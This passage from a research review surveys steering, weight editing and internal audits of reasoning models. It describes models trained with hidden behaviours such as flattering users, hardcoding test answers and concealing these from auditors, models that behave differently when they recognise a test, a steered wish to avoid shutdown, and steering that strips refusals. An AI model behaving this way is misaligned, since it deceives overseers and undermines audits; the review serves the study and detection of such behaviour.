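Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector just makes the word "wait" more likely. They projected the base model's vector directly onto the model's output vocabulary and found that it did not favour backtracking words. The backtracking vector also had a much larger effect than several controls, including random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. However, noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

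The researchers measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm". They read the sentences this method flagged and judged about 83% to be real examples. The word count agreed less well with GPT-4o's labels, especially when steering was stronger. The direction was also active in much of the model's ordinary text and did not reliably coincide with backtracking. The researchers think it is one of several signals that trigger the behaviour. They studied only one reasoning model.

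The result suggests that reasoning training taught the model to respond in a new way to something the base model already represented.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from its base model. They grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind. The base model then solved maths problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

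They did this for nine pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, had learned through reinforcement learning alone. Four were distilled versions of R1, and the ninth, QwQ, had learned from written reasoning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The three largest pairs gave these results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and MATH500, which is harder:

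| Reasoning model, 32 billion parameters | Base model, GSM8K | Steered base model, GSM8K | Reasoning model, GSM8K | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| R1 distilled | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29.1% | 14.3% |

Across all model sizes and three sets of maths problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% for the distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones.

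Although the reasoning model was helping throughout, it seems unlikely that it passed the answers along through its choices. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens and had at most 15 vectors to choose from. When the team kept the reasoning model's choices but replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same size in two of these pairs, the steered model did worse than the unsteered base model.

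The result for distilled models is harder to interpret. Distillation may have taught them new kinds of reasoning, or the team may have failed to find the right vectors, as it acknowledges. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering closed essentially none of the gap. This fits what Ward and colleagues found with the same model. The base model has the backtracking signal, but adding more of it has no effect because the base model hasn't learned to use it. R1 had both kinds of training, so these experiments don't show which group it would resemble.

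Some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from simple changes in behaviour. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train only a steering vector. A vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully retrained one. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" after each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

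So a single opening word produced more than a third of the benefit of full retraining on these maths tests. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector favoured the word "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently and often did better. In earlier work, the same group had matched full retraining by training one vector for every layer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation, that means training about 100,000 numbers.

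Steering vectors trained this way sometimes work on related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its chat version 94% as much as vectors trained on the chat version itself. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the 7-billion-parameter chat model worse. People can share the vectors as tiny files, but they would have to test them again on each derivative model.

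### Censored answers and skipped reasoning

Steering can also change which subjects a model will discuss. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three Qwen models distilled from R1 on 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. They recorded how often each model refused and how often it skipped its reasoning.

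| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning, harmful prompts | Skipped reasoning, sensitive prompts | Refused, harmful prompts | Refused, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2% | 60% | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 5% | 75% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen 32B | 3% | 75% | 26% | 44% |

All three models refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. At least 95% of the refusals on sensitive prompts came without reasoning, close to the 96% that Rager and colleagues found in the 70-billion-parameter version. On another 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, the models skipped reasoning but still answered, often in line with the government's position. A test that counts only refusals would miss those cases.

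In the 7-billion-parameter model, Cyberey and Evans found a direction that closely tracked how likely the model was to skip its reasoning. Steering along it made the model more or less likely to reason, depending on which way they steered. When steering restored its reasoning, the model gave information it had previously withheld. For example, it listed reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship.

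The evidence for better answers consists of examples like this one, so it is weaker than the evidence for R1 1776, which its developers tested on more than 1,000 prompts. In one of the examples, the unsteered model answered a question about Taiwan's independence by repeating the One-China principle. With moderate steering it acknowledged that the question was complicated, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. The experiment doesn't show whether steering removed a block on what the model could say or pushed it towards a different political position.

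The same paper also reports experiments that steered ordinary refusals in eight open-weights chat models that don't write out long reasoning. On one benchmark of harmful requests, steering reduced the average probability of refusal from 66–97%, depending on the model, to 2–16%. Steering in the opposite direction raised the probability of refusing harmless requests from 3% or less to 47–100%. A company that runs a model on its own servers could use this to make it more cautious for some users, such as children, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can steer it in either direction.

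### Side effects

Strong steering damages a model's other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried to find out how strongly a model can be steered before the damage becomes unacceptable. The study covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a stated wish to avoid being shut down.

Raj first chose the best layer for each behaviour, then the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. The behavioural effects carried over well, but with a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This figure rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

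The 1-point test was strict. Raj required the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit, so a setting could fail because of statistical uncertainty alone. Even so, some settings that passed on all three benchmarks harmed abilities that those benchmarks didn't cover. Raj also measured the main effects on questions with two possible answers, and these effects did not always carry over when the model wrote freely.

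The effect of a given vector also depends on the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues built steering methods with English examples and tried them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question. In English too, stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

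### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone can prompt a model to behave differently without access to its weights, so steering is worthwhile only if it does something that a prompt can't. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested how well each method made the models bring a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities.

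Every steering method that produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. Steering's advantage was its adjustable strength, which let some methods reach very strong effects. But these experiments steered ordinary chat models towards concepts, which are easy to ask for in a prompt. It's much less clear that a prompt would work as well for a behaviour that training has taught the model to avoid, like the censored reasoning in R1's distilled models.

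*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on logic problems. It examines a common error in which a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. Models tend to call this argument invalid because its conclusion is false.

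The team rewrote each argument with letters in place of the nouns, so that there was nothing to believe or disbelieve. They then trained small networks to predict the activations for the abstract version from the activations for the original. During the test, they blended this prediction into the model's activations. Each argument therefore got its own adjustment, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for every prompt.

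They compared accuracy on arguments where believability points to the right verdict (valid with a believable conclusion, or invalid with an unbelievable one) with accuracy on arguments where it points to the wrong one. Each model's score was its overall accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between the two. A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20 percentage points would score 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. They compared steering with fine-tuning and with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning on three models:

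| Model | Unchanged | Step-by-step prompt | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

Steering did far better than prompting, but the comparison favours steering because its small networks had trained on roughly 1,850 arguments with the same 24 logical forms as the test, while the prompted models had no such training. Fine-tuning used the same kind of training data, so it is the fairer comparison. It did slightly better than steering on two models and worse on the third. To save computing, the team tested prompting and fine-tuning on only one of the three data splits it used for steering, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

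The side effects also depended on the strength of the steering. Maraia and colleagues measured the steered models' perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text. It rose by no more than 5% at the best settings, but by more than 10% at high strengths. Steering also lowered scores more on factual subjects than on logic and algebra, as one would expect from a method that suppresses what the model knows about dolphins. Users can turn steering off for the next question, which they can't do with fine-tuning.

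The benefit was smaller in some languages. With networks trained only on English, the average score across six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English, and from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu it rose only from 52.0 to 68.4.

### Larger models

The largest model steered in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of the size of Kimi K3. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a larger model, the full 671-billion-parameter R1. In that study, Hazra and others used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, and found features for backtracking and other reasoning behaviours that could be used for steering.

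Newer methods also adjust the steering as the model reasons. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes one called ReBalance, which changes its steering vector during the answer to keep the model from thinking for too long or too little. The paper also proposes another method, which steers the model towards steps that make progress on the problem.

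Computing a difference-of-means vector requires running the model but not training it, so anyone with the hardware to run K3 and record its activations could try this. The results might differ from those on small distilled models, because K3's later layers could still use residual streams from before the point where the program added the vector.

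## Experiments that edit chosen parameters

Unlike steering, weight editing changes a model permanently. The experimenter calculates new values for a small set of parameters and saves them in the model file, so anyone who copies the file also copies the change. The edited model runs as fast as the original. Steering alters the computation as the model runs, but Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Steer2Edit* that the optimised programs that serve models to many users are generally designed for a fixed computation. An edited model works in those programs without adjustment.

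In editing, the experimenter calculates the new parameter values with a formula instead of reaching them through repeated small corrections, as in fine-tuning. The formula usually needs a direction in activation space, which the experimenter can find in the same way as a steering vector.

### Finding the heads that shorten reasoning

R1's distilled models sometimes write a very short chain of thought and then give a wrong answer. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) tried to correct this in *ThinkEdit* by editing the models' weights. On MATH-Level5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, they found that accuracy was about 20% lower when the reasoning was short, although one would expect short reasoning to go with easier questions and so with higher accuracy.

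They collected answers to 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K from each of three distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They put answers with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning in one group and those with fewer than 100 in another. The difference between the two groups' means gave a reasoning-length direction at every layer.

The team first used these directions to steer the models. Steering them towards shorter reasoning consistently lowered accuracy. Steering them towards longer reasoning didn't reliably raise it. On GSM8K, this improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10% but reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by about the same amount. Steering in the middle layers had the largest effect, so the team looked there for the components responsible.

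It concentrated on attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head gathers information into a short vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. Because the heads' contributions simply add up, the team could measure each one separately. It averaged a head's contribution over the short answers and calculated how far that average pointed towards short reasoning:

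$$\overline{C}^{h}_{\text{short}} = \langle \overline{C}^{h}, -\hat{v} \rangle$$

Here $\overline{C}^{h}$ is the average contribution of head $h$, and $\hat{v}$ is the reasoning-length direction at that layer, scaled to unit length. The minus sign is there because $\hat{v}$ points towards longer reasoning. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored much higher than the others, and the team selected the top 2%.

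In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 20 heads out of 1,024. Each output matrix has 128 rows and 4,096 columns, or 524,288 weights. The edit therefore changes about 10.5 million weights, or 0.13% of the model, in line with the 0.1% the paper reports.

### The projection formula

Sun and colleagues replaced the output matrix $W_o$ of each selected head with

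$$W_o \leftarrow W_o \left( I - (-\hat{v})(-\hat{v})^{\top} \right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The formula treats activations as rows, so the head's short vector stands to the left of $W_o$. The edit takes each row of $W_o$, finds the part that lies along $\hat{v}$ and subtracts it.

For an example with two numbers per activation, let $\hat{v}$ be (0.6, 0.8) and let the rows of $W_o$ be (2, 1) and (1, 3):

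$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both new rows are at right angles to $\hat{v}$ (for the first, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0), so the head can no longer write along that direction. Before the edit, an input of (1, 0) produced the output (2, 1), which includes 2 units of $\hat{v}$, and an input of (0, 1) produced (1, 3), which includes 3 units. The edit removes the full amount in each case, whereas a steering vector would add or subtract the same amount both times.

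The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the edit removes whatever a head writes along this direction, including any push towards longer reasoning. It should lengthen short answers only because the team picked heads that on average push towards shorter reasoning.

Multiplying out the brackets gives $W_o - (W_o\hat{v})\hat{v}^{\top}$, which subtracts the product of one column and one row from $W_o$. This is a rank-one change, like the one a rank-1 adapter makes, except that ThinkEdit calculates the numbers in one step instead of learning them through training.

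### How much ThinkEdit improved accuracy

Accuracy rose by 2.43 percentage points overall and by 5.44 points where reasoning had been short. The team tested the three models on GSM8K (1,319 problems), elementary mathematics from the MMLU benchmark (378), the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH set (437 and 1,324), and MATH-500. It ran each test ten times and allowed up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning.

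The overall figure is the average change across the 15 combinations of model and test, and nearly half of the total comes from the smallest model's result on the MMLU questions. Its score there rose by 17.72 points, from 68.52% to 86.24%. Sun and colleagues read its answers and found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and the edited one followed it more reliably, so part of the gain probably came from answering in the right form. The average gain across the other 14 combinations is 1.34 points. On MATH-Level5 and MATH-500, no model gained as much as one point, and the smallest model got slightly worse on MATH-Level5.

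The 5.44-point figure compares the shortest 5% of answers before the edit with the shortest 5% afterwards, which may be answers to different problems. If the edit lengthened the reasoning on some hard problems, the answers to those problems would drop out of the shortest group, and accuracy in that group could rise even if no answer had changed from wrong to right.

The scores before editing also suggest that short reasoning was a less widespread problem than the paper's opening implies. The shortest 5% of answers were less accurate than the model's average in only 6 of the 15 combinations. On GSM8K, they were more accurate than average for all three models.

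The edit changed the length of the reasoning as intended. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the shortest 5% of chains of thought grew from an average of 160 tokens to 305. Across all answers, the average length rose by about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest. One problem asks how many handshakes take place when players on three teams of four shake hands three times with each opponent and once with each teammate. The original model counted every handshake between teams twice and answered 306. The edited model also started badly, but checked its work and reached the correct answer, 162.

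Sun and colleagues revised the method for the version they presented at a conference in November 2025. They edited about 4% of the heads and 0.2% of the parameters, and reported gains of 3.34 points overall and 6.39 points on short reasoning. They also published the edited models, including one with 32 billion parameters, and gave these accuracy scores in the model card on Hugging Face, *ThinkEdit-deepseek-qwen-14b*:

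| Distilled model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, edited | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, edited | Average gain on all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.2% | 84.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 5.6 points |
| Llama 8B | 82.3% | 89.4% | 87.3% | 88.1% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen 14B | 90.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 91.9% | 1.1 points |
| Qwen 32B | 93.0% | 95.3% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.8 points |

The benefit shrinks as the models get larger, partly because the larger ones had less room to improve. Accuracy on GSM8K, the source of the problems used to find the direction, clearly improves at every size. All five tests are mathematical, so they don't measure whether the edit affected the models' knowledge of other subjects, their writing or their refusals.

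According to the model card, users should run the edited models exactly as they would run DeepSeek's. Someone who received an edited model under the original DeepSeek name would have no obvious sign that anyone had changed it.

*Steer2Edit*, from the same research group, turns a steering vector into edits of many components at once. It scores every attention head, and every neuron in each layer's feed-forward network, by how closely its usual output aligns with the vector. It then strengthens components whose output aligns, weakens those whose output points the opposite way, and leaves most of the rest unchanged. Each change is again rank one. The aim this time was to shorten reasoning. At the same level of task performance, the method beat the best steering method in the comparison by 12.2% on reasoning length. Researchers have also used edits of this kind to change how readily a model refuses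 requests.

### Rank-one edits of stored facts

Earlier work on editing tried to change individual facts. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. In their standard example, they edited a model so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

ROME treats one matrix in a middle layer as a store that maps a subject to what the model knows about it. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", that matrix receives an activation $k$ and produces the output $Wk$, which helps lead to the answer "Paris". A short optimisation finds another output, $y$, that leads to "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is then

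$$W' = W + \frac{(y - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

With the new matrix, the input $k$ gives exactly $y$. Any other input $x$ receives the same change multiplied by $k^{\top}x / k^{\top}k$. If $k$ is (2, 0), the input (0, 3) is unaffected because its dot product with $k$ is zero, but (1, 3) receives half of the change. The full method uses statistics about typical inputs to reduce this spillover, but can't eliminate it because a model uses overlapping activations for related subjects.

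Early tests often used the same prompt to make an edit and to check it, so they missed much of what could go wrong. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked directly might still place it beside the Seine in other answers. *ThinkEval* tests for this by following chains of related facts. It evaluated ROME and four later methods, including MEMIT, which can make many edits at once, and AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge. All five struggled to prevent the model from inferring the old fact indirectly while also preserving related knowledge. The problem is probably worse for reasoning models, because they write out the kind of intermediate steps that can lead back to the old fact.

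Editing can also distort a model's confidence. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave their answers with how often those answers were right. After editing, the models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. A test that counts only correct answers would not detect this.

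Given these results, editing out facts one at a time is unlikely to remove a dangerous body of knowledge from a model. Casper and colleagues likewise describe knowledge as difficult to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it.

### Sparse autoencoders

To compute the reasoning-length direction, the ThinkEdit team had to know in advance what it was looking for and sort examples accordingly. A sparse autoencoder can suggest directions without labelled examples. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation $h$ as a combination of a few items from a long list:

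$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The vector $f$ has one number for each item, or feature, and usually many more numbers than $h$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in activation space. Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is most active. They can use its direction to steer the model or to decide which parameters to edit.

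Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in R1-type models. They had noticed that these models consistently use words associated with human reasoning, and hypothesised that the words mark particular moments in the model's internal process. They report that strengthening the features they found improved reasoning. However, a feature found through these words might represent the words more than any reasoning behind them. Ward and colleagues also had to test this possibility for their backtracking vector.

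*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) comes closer to editing parameters. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 distilled model trained from it, using a sparse network that approximates how this training changed each layer's computation and splits the change into separate features. Only 2.4% of the features, about 5,600, were responsible for words of hesitation. Removing these features selectively reversed one effect of reasoning training and shortened the model's answers, often without reducing accuracy. But the features belong to an approximation of the retrained model, so anyone who wanted to publish an edited version would still have to transfer the change to the original weights or distribute the extra network.

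Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained two sparse autoencoders on the full R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public sparse autoencoders for a true reasoning model, or for any model of that size. According to the model card, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the company also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, for researchers who can't run R1.

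R1 was harder to steer than models that don't write out their reasoning. According to rakaar's notes on the post, in *Paper of the Day*, steering failed when it began with the first token of the response and worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, which restates what the user asked. Goodfire's experiments changed R1's activations, not its weights, so they don't show that weight edits guided by these features would work at that scale. Casper and colleagues cite the project as an example of independent safety research that the release of R1 made possible.

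### Fine-tuning, steering and editing compared

Fine-tuning needs the most memory, though small models need only a modest amount. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) says it is feasible to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 on a single graphics processor. A ThinkEdit projection needs no more hardware than a steering vector, but training a new sparse autoencoder first adds a lot of computation.

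Editing gives the most control over which parameters change, but changing only a few can still have wide effects, as it did in the work on emergent misalignment. The heads that ThinkEdit alters process every request, including those that don't involve mathematics.

The three methods also leave different traces. A person with both the original and the modified file can subtract one from the other. After a ThinkEdit projection, the difference is zero everywhere except in a few output matrices, where it is rank one for each head. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Steering leaves the file untouched, so an inspector would have to examine the program that runs the model to detect it. A customer who reaches the model through someone else's server sees only its answers and can't make any of these checks. Even with both files, a comparison shows that someone changed the model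 but may not show what the change does.

| | Fine-tuning | Steering | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | From ten examples to hundreds of thousands | Examples with the behaviour and a comparison set | The same as steering for a behaviour; a single statement for a fact |
| Computing power needed | Enough to train the model or an adapter | Enough to run the model, plus a small cost for every token | Enough to run the model while calculating the edit; nothing extra afterwards |
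| Permanence | Lasts, in the weights or an adapter file | Ends when the program stops adding the vector | Lasts, in the weights |
| Precision | Low: the trainer chooses the examples but not their effect on each weight | Medium: a chosen direction and layer, usually with the same push for every input | High for the choice of weights; less certain for behaviour |
| Known side effects | Weaker refusals, broad misalignment, some lost ability | Less fluent text and lower scores, especially at high strength | Damage to related facts, distorted confidence; little testing of reasoning models outside mathematics |
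| Detection by others | Fairly easy with the original file for comparison | Impossible from the file alone | Easy with the original file, and the comparison shows which matrices changed |

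## Audits that look inside the model

Comparing two weight files can show that someone changed a model, but an auditor also needs to know how the model behaves. An auditor with only input-output access has to judge this from the replies, and from the chain of thought if the developer shows it. An auditor with the weights can also check the replies and the chain of thought against the model's activations.

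### Probes and causal tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from a model's activations. An auditor can find a direction for that concept from pairs of prompts that differ only in it, in the same way as a steering vector. The probe's score for a new prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = a(x)^{\top}\hat{v}$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to unit length.

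Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (4, 1) for prompts that mention a real user and (1, 5) for prompts that mention a test. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so $\hat{v}$ is (0.6, −0.8). A new prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores 0.4. One with (1, 3) scores −1.8, so it looks more like a test.

Researchers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks two random prompts, one of each kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

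A good probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could detect that an equation came with instructions in French, although the language makes no difference to the solution. To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor needs a causal test, which means steering the model along the probe's direction and checking whether its behaviour changes. The auditor can also compare the probe with the chain of thought. If the probe indicates that the model recognised that it was being tested, and the chain of thought never mentions this, the chain of thought leaves out part of the computation.

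### Is input-output access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to send a model prompts and read its replies. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied mainly on that kind of access.

Their main argument is that no finite number of good replies can rule out a failure, although a single bad reply proves that it exists. Internal access lets an auditor search more widely by using gradients to find inputs that cause failures, disturbing the activations directly, or fine-tuning the model to expose abilities that its refusals hide.

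They give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with only input-output access can collect examples in which the model doesn't do this. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier couldn't predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to adapt to. But the classifier might fail only because the information is stored in a more complicated form than it can detect, and its success wouldn't prove that the model adapts its answers.

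Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a model's internals without the developer publishing its weights, either through a special API or at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results, which most open-weights releases leave out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), published later the same year, defends the simpler kind of audit. It argues that input-output access should be the minimum requirement, because it works for any model design and the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Calling this access a minimum is compatible with the earlier paper, since a minimum can still be insufficient. The guarantee is more doubtful, because it fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

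*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can't use hidden knowledge without representing it somewhere, which is a good reason to expect internal tools to do better at finding secrets. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and external tools and got a less encouraging result. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

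With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools, none of which reads activations, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use a second model to write many varied prompts, and make the target continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation or begin its answer with given words. Internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering models towards honesty was harmful overall, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

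The agent was part of the problem. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that passed tests by hardcoding the answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still failed to identify the behaviour. In another case, the same tool raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. With each of two tools that don't read activations, the agent succeeded in 15.

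These results don't show that chat access is enough for an audit. The three best tools need control over the exact text that enters the model. Anyone running the weights has that control, but a closed service may not offer it. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's success on such models carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, human teams with only input-output access could not identify deliberately underperforming models.

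### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make an audit misleading even if every reply is accurately recorded and graded. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of cases when it takes the user to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the auditor will measure a 2% rate of bad behaviour, which is a fifth of the true rate.

In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a Nemotron model, one of Nvidia's open-weights models, to add type hints (notes on what kind of value each variable holds) to its Python code during tests but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. The team derived a direction from pairs of prompts, one with "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and steered the model along it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues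 report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that steering towards deployment reduced the behaviour the model had learned to show in tests.

So steering can make a model act as if nobody is testing it, at least when researchers introduced the difference in behaviour themselves and know how to count it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that advantage. If steering changed nothing, either the model already behaved the same whether or not it was being tested, or the vector didn't work.

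### Internal recognition and written recognition

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in six open-weights models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, which they hadn't trained to behave differently in tests. They used Hua's 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe for each layer, then tested the probes on real conversations with ChatGPT and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

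The result depended heavily on the layer, and in several layers of the Olmo models the probe did worse than chance. The real conversations also differed from the benchmark in topic, style and length. The pairs used to build the probe hold these constant, so the probe is less likely to have learned to detect them, but it still could have.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the probe's scores and GPT-5.4's grades stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. However, a correlation would have been hard to detect in this data. Only about five of Nemotron's 3,000 responses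 scored above 0, and every prompt came from the same benchmark.

The causal test gave clearer results. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the "evaluation" side, and in three of them the average grade rose as expected, by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo and 0.2 in the larger one. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. This shows that the direction affects whether a model writes about being tested, but the experiment didn't measure whether it affects how safely the model behaves.

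Olmo's developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, so the researchers could also see when the distinction appeared. It was already present in the base models and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning. It barely changed after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the directions at later stages. Outside researchers can't do this kind of study when a developer releases only the finished weights.

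### A model that marks its answers

To check a detector of unspoken awareness, researchers need to know which prompts the model believed were tests. To make a model reveal this, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep adding the sign without mentioning the sign or the test in its reasoning.

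The team tried to change how often the sign appeared by adding a sentence to the system prompt or by steering with Hua's direction. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the sign for four sets of prompts.

| Condition | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | WildChat (real conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about testing | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
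| Prompt: this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Prompt: this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt: this is deployment | 98.3 | 61.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Steering towards evaluation | 99.9 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Steering towards deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts worked better than vectors. This is true of the best prompt in each direction, but the results depended heavily on the wording. On all 14 sets of prompts they tested, steering towards deployment reduced the sign more than the prompt about deployment did. A developer also can't rely on the stronger prompt in a real audit, since a model that is good at recognising tests may still recognise one when told it isn't being tested.

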